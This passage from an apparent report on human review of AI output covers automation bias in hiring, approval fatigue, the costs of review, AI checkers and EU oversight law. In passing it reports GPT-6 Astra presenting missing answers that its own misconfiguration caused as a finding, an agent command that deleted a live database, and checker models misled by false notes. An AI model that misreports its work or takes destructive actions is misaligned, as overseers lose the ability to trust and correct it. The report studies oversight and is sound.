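With moderate bias, the participants' choices matched the tool's preferences almost exactly. With severe bias, they followed the tool slightly less, about 90% of the time. For the low-paid jobs, people chose mostly white candidates 41% of the time without advice, and followed severe bias in either direction about 85% of the time.

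A reviewer who accepted both white candidates from a severely biased tool still had to pick a third person, and the only qualified candidates left were not white, so "up to 90%" does not mean that 90% of the people chosen were white. On these figures, each white candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others about 55%, a selection-rate ratio of about 0.58. Without advice the ratio was about 1, so the reviewers chose fairly on their own but passed on most of the tool's bias when they had its advice.

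Having a low opinion of the tool did little to protect participants from its bias. When the tool was severely biased against white candidates, participants who called its recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour those candidates for well-paid jobs. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, though these comparisons were exploratory.

In the study's most hopeful but weakest result, some participants took an implicit-association test before choosing, which raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by up to 13%. The test is a sorting task that measures how quickly people link, for example, a racial group with high status, and many employers use it in bias training. The overall interaction between the order of the tasks and the status of the job was significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, and people's scores on the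 test did not predict their choices. The result justifies another experiment but is too weak for an employer to rely on, although some accounts treat it as a proven remedy.

The simulation also made it easy to follow the tool's advice, because the four qualified candidates were about equally good and accepting biased advice did not mean choosing a weaker one. The experiment therefore does not show that people would choose a clearly worse white candidate over a better Black one. The participants were not professional recruiters, had no colleagues to answer to and would never meet the people they chose. But near-ties are common when hundreds apply for one job, and the four-minute limit reflected the roughly one minute per résumé that recruiters often spend.

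### Recruiters at Jobindex

Kaya and Bogers found a seemingly opposite result in real work. They studied 27 months of records from the Danish job portal Jobindex, covering 58,765 jobs. For each job, the software recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the list before doing their own search, or skip it. They contacted an average of about 23 people per job.

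Each ratio below is the rate at which recruiters contacted women divided by the rate for men. The first row shows what the ratio would have been if Jobindex had automatically contacted the AI's top candidates.

| Route | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|
| AI's top candidates, no recruiter | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI list first | 0.85 |
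| – candidates they took from the list | 0.79 |
| – candidates they then found by searching | 0.88 |

Ratios also rose with the attention a candidate received. Among recruiters who looked at the list first, the ratio was 0.73 for candidates whose entry they saw, 0.78 for those they clicked on and 0.85 for those they contacted.

Recruiters and AI together thus produced the most balanced lists, but the advantage over recruiters alone is small and uncertain. It is 0.04 when calculated from the paper's table, but 0.063 in its text. Recruiters also chose when to look at the software's list, often according to how hard the job seemed. The software's own top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 in the jobs where recruiters looked and 0.70 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 where they did not. Balanced lists may therefore have been easier to produce for the jobs where recruiters looked, which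 could account for much of the 0.04.

The better evidence for human review comes from comparing the software's list with recruiters' picks from it, because both cover the same jobs. Without the recruiters, the software would have produced a ratio of 0.71. The recruiters' picks had a ratio of 0.79, which closed over a quarter of the gap between 0.71 and 1.

The figures in every row compare women and men among everyone with a CV online, whether or not they were qualified for the particular job. A ratio below 1 could therefore partly reflect the mix of vacancies, for example if many were for electricians, most of whom are men.

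### Why the two studies differ

Wilson's participants saw signs of race on every résumé, while Jobindex hid names, photos and gender from its recruiters. A recruiter who cannot see a candidate's gender has less chance to copy a preference for men, though some CVs will have revealed it anyway. The software was trained on data from an earlier period, when recruiters could see names and photos, and may have learned their habits.

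The Jobindex recruiters could also search the whole database if they were unhappy with the recommendations, and judging by the ratios, roughly three-quarters of the people they contacted came from those searches. Wilson's participants could only choose among five people, all of whom the tool had already commented on. The recruiters also did this work every day and got some feedback from candidates' replies. Reviewers may respond differently to racial bias than to gender bias, and their responses may differ between Denmark and the United States.

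The results conflict less than they seem to. Even at Jobindex, the candidates recruiters took from the AI list were less balanced than those they found themselves. The list still skewed their choices towards its own imbalance, though less than the advice in Wilson's experiment did. Professionals with time and their own sources of information seem able to correct part of a tool's bias, while hurried people who see only its recommendations mostly reproduce it.

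### Applicants the reviewer never sees

Many employers give recruiters less to work with than Jobindex does. They have software rank the applicants and ask a person to review only the top of the ranking. The résumé scorer in this report's opening example shortlisted 276 qualified applicants but wrongly rejected 24 others, all from group B. Even a recruiter who reviewed the shortlist perfectly would approve everyone on it and miss all 24 errors, because the rejected applicants aren't on the list.

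She would have to read some of the rejected applications, because they contain the information she needs. More time, better training or a healthier suspicion of AI would not help if she never opens them. A random sample of 50 from the 724 rejected applicants would contain fewer than two of the 24 on average. If the employer knows who belongs to group B, a sample of 50 from that group's 164 rejections would contain about seven, enough to show that something is wrong.

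The tool's influence can begin even earlier. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people who recruit in the United States. The interviewees believed they had the final say, yet they used AI to write job requirements, draw up the criteria for judging interviews and summarise what candidates had said. Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect". If a summary leaves out a candidate's best answer, a recruiter who relies on it may never learn of that answer, even though the decision is hers. The interviews show how recruiters can have full authority over a decision but little control over the information behind it. A sample of 22 cannot show how common this is.

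### Whether a person and an AI together beat either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to MIT Sloan, it covered 106 experiments with 370 separate results. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, although employers often hope that human review will not only catch errors but also combine different strengths to outperform either one. Combining people and AI reduced performance on decision-making tasks and improved it on content-creation tasks. It also improved performance where people alone did better than AI alone.

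That last pattern fits the break-even formula. A reviewer who is better at the task than the tool will mostly improve its output with her changes. If the tool is better, she has to recognise the few cases where it is wrong, because any other change makes the output worse.

The average is easy to misapply. Suppose a person is right 90% of the time, a tool 70% and the two together 85%. Vaccaro and colleagues would count the combination as a failure because the person alone does better. But an employer who would otherwise use the tool alone halves the errors by adding a reviewer. When the tool is more accurate than the person, though, a combination that does worse than the tool alone is a direct argument against review. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, according to The Living Library, so most of the tools were much weaker than today's. Stronger tools outperform people on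 more tasks, and those are the tasks where combinations did badly.

Later work with doctors suggests the same. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases and let half the physicians use a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians had to come up with their own questions for the model, so the trial tested their use of it more than their review of its answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* says that newer studies suggest larger benefits when doctors are also trained to use AI.

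A reviewer who often overrules an AI tool may look conscientious and still do harm. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people judged images with the help of AI advice that they knew was 85% accurate. Their own answers were right only about 25% of the time. One group had reason to think about how they would look to others. They followed the advice 4.5 percentage points less often, and their performance fell by 2.7 points. This matches the expected drop, since replacing the AI's answer with their own lowered accuracy by about 60 points, and 4.5% of 60 is 2.7.

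### Approving an agent's requests

Agents create a special case of the rare-error problem. A cautiously configured agent asks before it runs a command or changes a file, and the user clicks "approve" or "deny". After hundreds of harmless requests, many people approve without reading, which is called approval fatigue.

Suppose a coding agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 would do serious damage. Its user will see a dangerous request about once every ten working days. A user who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time and will get no warning that they have stopped reviewing. The dangerous request may also look like the rest. For example, the command that deleted PocketOS's live database identified its target only by a string of letters and digits.

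A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. In this example, a perfect reviewer would also approve 99.9% of requests. The only way to tell careless users from careful ones is to check what happened to the bad requests, which usually means adding harmless test requests that users should refuse.

Reviewers can learn more from each request when the agent asks less often. If it asks only before the two actions a day that can't be undone, there are far fewer requests to review and about one in 20 would deserve a refusal. A person is much more likely to stay alert at that rate. However, the agent's software must correctly distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones, or the dangerous command will run without a request.

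Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that reviewers can also lose the skills they need to check an agent's work. Some of the recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed already showed signs of this, and it seemed worst among junior staff. A reviewer who has never done the job without AI may not recognize a wrong answer.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan used evidence like this to argue against much existing policy in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that a person must keep discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement about a specific algorithmic output, which is close to what this report calls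 human review.

He first claims that people cannot do what these policies expect. Someone who clicks a button can satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions. Giving the person real discretion does not solve the problem, because people tend to overrule algorithms in the wrong cases. American judges, for instance, often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and some were harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score. Requiring meaningful involvement usually means adding explanations and transparency, which have not reliably improved people's judgement.

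His second claim is that a rule that relies on people to catch mistakes changes an agency's incentives. The agency can adopt a tool that it would otherwise have had to fix or reject, and if something goes wrong, it can blame the low-ranking reviewer. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit's police chief said that the investigation had failed, not the technology. The chief had chosen to use the technology, which by his own account was wrong 96% of the time.

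Green also finds a contradiction in how courts defend these tools. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing, and upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But consulting a score is pointless unless it can change the sentence, and if it can, the judge's independent view doesn't protect against the score's errors.

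One reply is that Green's evidence comes mostly from predictions, which a reviewer cannot look up. A judge deciding whether a defendant will commit another crime has only her own guess to compare with the algorithm's, whereas a lawyer can look up whether a case exists. The emissions experiment suggests that this difference matters, since people caught most of the errors they could see by comparing two numbers. Green's pessimism therefore applies more to risk scores and résumé rankings than to citations, quotations and refund policies, where a reviewer who checks will usually find the answer.

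Some evidence, though, suggests that human reviewers can correct a tool's output. Green himself mentions a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their screening tool's errors. The Jobindex recruiters made an unbalanced list more balanced. Both groups were professionals with information beyond the tool's output.

Gaube and colleagues share Green's worry about an illusion of control but draw a different conclusion from it. They treat the person who checks individual outputs as one of several layers of oversight, alongside people who monitor results over weeks and can change or withdraw the tool. They would judge the whole arrangement by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. This is a stronger answer to the claim that oversight cannot work than to the claim about incentives, because an agency could still describe an elaborate structure on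 paper and staff it with one tired clerk.

Green would require an agency to justify in writing why it needs the tool, and to produce evidence that its reviewers improve decisions, before the public approves the tool's use. He doesn't propose to remove people and let the algorithms decide. His evidence does not show that human review always fails, but the research gives an agency no reason to assume that review works until somebody has tested it.

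### What effective review requires

Looking again at a tool's output adds little, so a reviewer needs information that the tool has not already filtered. Someone checking a language model's draft needs the source document, such as the lease or court decision, and someone checking a ranking of applicants needs to see some of those who were rejected.

A reviewer also needs time and the authority to act on what she finds. If she has to explain every rejection to a manager but no approvals, she will learn to approve. Workload affects even good professionals. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the month-to-month swings in gender balance at Jobindex arose partly because managers told recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods.

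Competence means skill at the particular check, and seniority does not guarantee it. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than beginners, but passport officers who compared faces every day did no better than students. Choosing sceptical reviewers may help. In the emissions experiment, people who disliked AI and automation caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also made more false corrections. At Jobindex, however, differences between individual recruiters explained less than 3% of the variation in gender balance.

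Motivating reviewers is harder than it sounds. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and it made no clear difference. The bonus was only 75 pence, and many people may have been trying their best already. Money cannot help someone who does not know the rule that makes an answer wrong, though it might do more for a lawyer who could look up a case but doesn't.

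One of the more promising remedies that researchers have tested is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice. Green cites two studies in which this kind of step improved people's decisions with AI. Reviewers can compare their own answer with the tool's and look harder where the two differ. This does not remove the bias, however, since the pathologists in Rosbach's experiment had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and their final answers still gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own. Deciding first also means doing much of the work that the tool was meant to save, so an office might keep it for a sample of cases or for the most serious ones.

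Green reports that training reduces some kinds of automation bias but does not eliminate it, even when the training includes explicit instructions to check the output.

An employer can test its own reviewers by planting errors. If it adds 40 mistakes to ordinary work over a few months and the reviewers catch 24, their catch rate is probably between 45% and 74%. The employer should also count false corrections, because a reviewer who sends back everything would catch all 40. Someone must keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that the reviewers miss before the work reaches a customer.

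## What review costs, and what can replace it

Review can cost more than it saves, even when the reviewer catches most of a tool's errors. The fourth premise of the argument for review is that it costs no more than it saves. The second premise is that neither the tool nor an automatic check would flag enough of the failures. If the second premise is wrong, a reviewer could read far fewer outputs and provide nearly the same protection.

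### When a review pays for itself

As before, e is the tool's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and w the share of good outputs she spoils. If an average error does harm H, reviewing one output prevents harm worth e × c × H on average. The review itself costs R, mostly in the reviewer's time, and each spoiled output costs D. Review pays when

e × c × H > R + (1 − e) × w × D

Suppose 2% of the customer letters a tool drafts contain an error, and each error costs $1,000 on average. A clerk catches 60% of the errors, spends $5 worth of time on each letter and never spoils a good one. On average, each review prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $12 of harm for $5. If the office buys a better tool with an error rate of 0.5%, the same review prevents only $3 of harm and loses $2 per letter. Review saves money only when the error rate is above 5/(0.6 × 1,000), or about 0.83%.

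If the clerk also makes 4% of the good letters worse, at a cost of $200 each, the cost of reviewing a letter rises by $7.84 to $12.84. Review then loses money even with the worse tool.

Review can save more money than it costs and still miss a lot of errors. In 1,000 letters with a 2% error rate, the clerk catches 12 of the 20 errors and the other 8 go out. A second clerk who caught 60% of those 8 would prevent $4,800 of harm and cost $5,000. She would probably catch fewer, because the errors her colleague missed are likely to be harder to spot.

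The result also depends on whose losses the office counts. If a wrong letter costs a letting agency $100 and its tenant $900, review is worth $12 a letter to the two of them together but only $1.20 to the agency. An agency that counts only its own losses will drop a review that is well worth having.

Rare disasters can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose that with the better tool, one letter in 100,000 also contains a mistake that costs $10 million, such as giving up a claim the firm would have won. That adds $100 to the expected harm of every letter. Review would break even if the clerk caught 2% of these mistakes, and a clerk who caught 60% would prevent $63 of harm for each $5 spent. But an office that sends 1,000 letters a week would see such a mistake about once in two years, so it cannot measure how common they are or whether its clerk would notice one. Requiring a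 lawyer to sign any letter that gives up a claim would address this risk much more cheaply than having a clerk read every letter.

### How much AI work meets a professional standard

An error rate of 2% is plausible for short, routine outputs. AI tools fail much more often when they attempt a whole project.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often people judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Agents have improved very fast, but the best of these would still have given clients work worse than the professional's on almost three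 projects in five.

Results in programming are similar. FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written code changes on whether the people who maintain the software would accept them. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the first version of the test. Cognition has since changed the test, so those scores can't be compared with Fable 5.2's to measure progress.

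Epoch AI, a research group, tried to automate its own work by giving six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision. The models may have met mostly the easier requirements, so the 65% figure does not mean that they did about two-thirds of the work.

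One of the failures would have been hard to spot in a finished report. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A reader would have had to check the settings to discover that the output limit had caused them.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

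At these failure rates, review is well worth its cost. If a failed freelance project costs the client $200 and a $50 check finds nine failures in ten, checking Fable 5.2's work prevents about $106 of harm per project. Dropping review therefore makes sense only for outputs that a tool gets right almost every time. Basic charts are an example from Epoch's own work. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

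### Time spent checking and redoing

Few researchers have timed how long people spend checking AI output, and the best measurement comes from programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks in software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Screen recordings showed that the programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or roughly 11 minutes of a two-hour task. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

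METR, the nonprofit that ran the study, later repeated it with newer tools, and the results suggested that AI sped programmers up. But many programmers kept tasks they didn't want to do without AI out of the study, so METR did not trust the estimate.

The programmers in the first study also believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. Staff may therefore be badly wrong about how long checking takes, and an office would do better to time a few dozen reviews than to ask them.

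Sometimes the extra work falls on a colleague. Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, surveyed 1,150 American employees about AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't. 40% said they had received some in the past month, and they estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with. These figures are much weaker evidence than the screen recordings, because they rely on employees' memories and a loaded question, and the coaching company BetterUp helped to produce them. They do point to a gap in how companies measure savings, because an employee who saves an hour on a report may create two hours of work for the person who receives it.

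### Checking a random sample

An office that cannot review everything can check a random sample. If it checks 300 outputs and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because a tool with a 1% error rate would get through 300 checks without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

That holds only if the checker misses nothing. If she catches 60% of errors, 300 clean checks show only that the rate of errors she can detect is below 1%, and the true rate could be nearly 1.7%. A sample check therefore has to be more thorough than an ordinary review, with the source open and no time limit. The office can afford this because it checks fewer letters. At $15 each, 300 thorough checks cost $4,500, less than the $5,000 the clerk would cost for 1,000 letters.

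The office can also use the sample to judge whether full review is worth its cost. In the letters example, review breaks even at an error rate of 0.83%, and showing that the rate is lower takes about 360 thorough checks that find no errors.

Sampling does very little for the individual customer. If the office checks 5% of its letters, about 95% of the errors still go out. The sample helps the office decide whether to keep the tool, repair it or bring back full review, but the results go out of date whenever the supplier changes the model or customers start asking about something new. Even if 300 checked letters contain no errors, the office learns almost nothing about a mistake that occurs once in 100,000 letters.

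### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Reviewers are better used on the outputs most likely to be wrong. Ghani, an accounting manager at the telecoms company Ooredoo Qatar, describes how this can work when software reconciles transactions. The software holds any transaction it cannot match until a person reviews it, and people also check the high-confidence matches for errors.

Suppose the software flags 100 of the 1,000 letters as doubtful, and these contain 14 of the 20 errors. The clerk again catches 60% of the errors in the letters she checks.

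| Policy | Errors caught | Harm prevented | Cost of review | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 letters | 12 | $12,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| Review the 100 flagged letters | 8.4 | $8,400 | $500 | $7,900 |

Reviewing only the flagged letters gives a better return, though it lets through three or four more errors. The other 900 letters have an error rate of 0.67%, which is below the break-even rate, so reading them would cost $4,500 and prevent $3,600 of harm. If an average error cost $2,000 instead of $1,000, reading those letters would be worthwhile.

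Selective review depends on how good the flags are. A language model's own expressions of doubt are not enough, since Fable 5.2 gave no warning in more than half of its failures on a hard test of factual recall. An office can add signals that do not rely on the model's stated confidence, such as a large sum of money, a missing source document or two attempts that give different answers. It also has to check a sample of the unflagged outputs, as Ghani's advice about confident matches implies, to find out when the flags stop working.

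### Ranking decisions for an audit

Reviewers need a different signal to find bias, because a biased decision can look sound when read on its own. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) proposes scoring each applicant twice, once as they are and once with their sex, race and age changed to those of the favoured group. The difference between the scores shows how much those attributes counted, and an auditor starts with the largest differences.

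In Barach's main test, about 0.9% of the decisions were rejections that this change would have reversed. Reviewing the top 5% of the ranking found 55% of these harmed candidates, while reviewing 5% of decisions chosen because the person belonged to a disadvantaged group found only 6%. Review became much less efficient further down the ranking. Finding 80% of the harmed candidates required reviewing 34% of all decisions, and finding 90% required reviewing 54%.

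The records are real, but they come from a well-known set of American census data, and no employer made any of these decisions. Barach treated an income above $50,000 as passing the screening. He trained the screening model himself and gave it sex, race and age directly. The model was extremely biased, selecting women at 7.8% of the rate for men. The results show that the method can work on real people's records, but not how many wronged applicants it would find at a company.

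The ranking is also more complicated than it needs to be. The software already calculates whether the change would reverse each decision, so it could list the reversals instead. These made up 8% of all decisions and by definition included every harmed candidate.

More seriously, the audit, like name-swap tests, misses any proxy it was not set up to change. In Barach's own data, for example, correcting every reversed decision raised the ratio for women only to 0.449, because education and working hours, which he had counted as merit, also differed between the sexes. Employers must also know each applicant's sex, race and age to run the audit, and many do not.

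### Checks that need no judgement

Some errors can be established without a person or an AI having to make a judgment. A search exposes invented court cases and quotations, and comparing the numbers within a document also catches errors surprisingly often. Ghani gives the example of a report that EY Canada withdrew in May 2026. Its summary valued the world's loyalty points at more than $200 billion, of which 30% to 50% were unused, but later pages put the unused points alone at more than $200 billion.

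The equivalent for computer code is to run it. In *Delulu*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) used this to build a test of AI checkers. They took 1,951 examples of code from public projects in seven programming languages and paired each genuine passage with a version in which one element was false, such as an instruction to load a nonexistent component from a real library. They ran both versions and kept a pair only if the genuine one worked and the false one failed with the expected error.

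Running the code settled every case, but only because these errors stop a program from working. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), a companion study by Erfanian and colleagues, describes an error that does not stop the program. The documentation for a counter said the first number would be 1, but a model wrote code that started at 2. The program ran normally and would have passed a test that checked only whether the numbers went up, because a test can find only the mistakes its author thought of.

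Setting up such a check also takes work. Only about 5% of the files collected for *Delulu* could run without the rest of the project they came from.

### AI models as checkers

Where no lookup or test exists, an office can use a second AI model to check the first one's output. This costs a few cents, so it could be worthwhile even when errors are far too rare to justify a person's time.

Erfanian and colleagues showed their examples to eight models without running the code. A model got a pair right if it accepted the genuine version and rejected the false one. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, getting 92.1% of pairs right, but only 83.4% when the false element was an imported component. GPT-4o-mini did worst, with 52.3%.

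These examples were harder than ordinary mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the false versions to be plausible. A pair stayed in the test only if at least one of four other models accepted the false version or at least two rejected the genuine one. A checker's miss rate on everyday code may therefore be much lower. The models tested are also weaker than the best ones now on sale.

False alarms also matter. Opus 4.5 accepted about 6% of the false versions and rejected about 2% of the genuine ones. If 20 passages in 1,000 contained an invented element and all were as hard as these, it would catch about 19 of the 20 and raise about 18 false alarms. That is too many false alarms for correcting code automatically, since nearly half of its corrections would be to code that was already right. But it would work very well for choosing what a person should check, leaving 37 passages to examine instead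 of 1,000.

Adding more checkers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Two checkers that each miss 6% of errors would together miss 0.36% if their mistakes were unrelated, but 6% if they always missed the same errors. The *Delulu* results suggest some overlap. Imported components were the hardest category for five of the eight models, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and undefined variables were the easiest for all eight. A model has to know what a library contains to recognise a false import, and models trained on similar text probably have similar gaps in that knowledge.

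False information can also mislead a checker. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked AI models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes that appeared to come from another program. Some notes described a missing safety check as present. These false assurances reduced the share of real flaws that the models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because the models checked the code for the supposed problem and didn't find it.

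This is automation bias in a machine, and instructions did not reliably correct it. The wording that worked best in the first trials failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new code. Checking each note against the code in a separate step, then showing the model which notes were false, worked better. That recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for another was about half as large and could have been due to chance. An office that uses one model to check another should therefore withhold from the checker the first model's claims that it has verified its sources, or have the checker test each claim separately.

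Models are also poor judges of their own work. In Epoch's November trial, Hong found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. A company that lets a model choose between its own draft and an employee's correction may end up with the draft even when the correction is better.

The second premise of the argument for review is therefore false for failures that a lookup or a test run can catch, such as a nonexistent function, but true for failures that take judgement to catch, such as a real case that the writer has misread.

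### Removing review in stages

The best argument for ending individual review is that the money can do more good elsewhere. With the better letter-writing tool, 1,000 letters contain five errors, which do $5,000 of harm. Reviewing every letter costs $5,000 and leaves two errors in place. The office could instead use that money to fully compensate the customers harmed by all five errors. This works only if those customers notice the mistake and money can put it right, which is true of most refunds but very few medical decisions.

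Medicine provides the best field evidence that less review can be safe. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. Kristina Lång of Lund University led a trial called MASAI, which randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to either that procedure or one that used software. The software first rated each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read those rated 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the rating.

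The new procedure cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. It found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the old one, and the share of healthy women called back for further tests hardly changed (1.5% against 1.4%). To check whether the software had led radiologists to overlook other cancers, the researchers followed the women for two years and counted the cancers found between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's preset standard for showing that the new procedure was no worse.

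The trial had safeguards that most offices lack. A comparison group showed what would have happened without the change, the researchers checked safety partway through, and the follow-up could reveal errors missed at the time. A radiologist also still looked at every mammogram, so MASAI is good evidence for dropping a second reader in most cases, but it did not test removing human review entirely.

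Utah has gone further, with a trial announced in January 2026 that lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines without a doctor's approval. The system cannot start a new treatment, and the trial excludes some riskier drugs, including those for pain and attention disorders. Doctors had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could issue others in that class by itself.

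If all 250 are right, the error rate is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. That limit may be good enough for a medicine where a mistake means an extra trip to the pharmacy, but it is far too high for one where a mistake can put someone in hospital. Only continued checks after the doctors step back could lower it.

Requiring a trial with no errors would also reject many good tools. A tool that is wrong in one of every 200 cases on average would make at least one mistake in 250 cases about 71% of the time. A longer trial that allows a few minor errors can distinguish good tools from bad ones more reliably, provided the organisation decides beforehand how many errors, and of what kind, would lead it to reinstate human review.

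## Legal duties to review, and who answers for a failure

The law may require human review even when an office doesn't consider it worthwhile. The rules mostly cover decisions about people, such as whom to hire, promote or dismiss, and not ordinary letters and reports. Several have changed in the past year, and two more American ones take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Which tools it covers at work |
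|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | In force since 25 May 2018; amendments proposed | Tools that take significant decisions alone |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Delayed to 2 December 2027 for employment tools | Tools intended for recruiting or managing workers |
| UK data protection law | New version in force since 5 February 2026 | Tools that take significant decisions without meaningful human involvement |
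| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since 5 July 2023 | Tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion |
| California, employment discrimination rules | In force since 1 October 2025 | Tools that make or help to make employment decisions |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | In force since 1 January 2026 | AI used in employment decisions |
| California, privacy rules | Apply from 1 January 2027 | Tools that replace human decisions |
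| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Applies from 1 January 2027; detailed rules were still in draft in October | Tools that materially influence decisions |

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, these include workplace tools intended to target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. They also include tools for deciding on promotion or dismissal, monitoring performance, and allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits.

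A high-risk tool stays on the list even if a person reviews its output. The European Commission's *Employment* page treats software that ranks applicants as high-risk even when recruiters are free to override it, because the ranking is a main input to their decision. An interview scheduler is exempt because it has no part in choosing candidates. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement matters only as evidence that the tool's own task is narrow, is preparatory or improves finished human work, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. The Act also reaches beyond the EU, so a US or British company that assesses candidates based in the EU may have to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*.

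The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system to be designed so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, monitor it for malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also enable that person to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The European Commission's *Article 26* also lists duties to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, and tell applicants when it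 helps make decisions about them.

Neither article requires a person to approve every output. In Baum and Laux's terms, a switch can be enough, provided the oversight suits the risk. For remote face recognition, however, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. That rule would apply to shop alerts like Rite Aid's in any EU country that allowed them, but not to a courier's selfie check, because Annex III excludes software that only confirms a person's claimed identity.

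The explicit mention of automation bias is welcome, but awareness is a weak remedy because training reduces the bias without removing it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on developers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce. An employer can easily prove that it ran a training session, but not that a reviewer was still alert after 200 files. The share of planted errors that a reviewer catches would be much better evidence, but neither article requires employers to measure it.

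Besides human oversight, the Act sets other requirements for developers, such as those on data quality and accuracy. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the developer has met these other requirements.

None of these duties yet applies to employment tools. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by that date stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer that buys a résumé ranker now could use it unchanged for years without an Article 14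 overseer. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, however, the product may well come under the Act.

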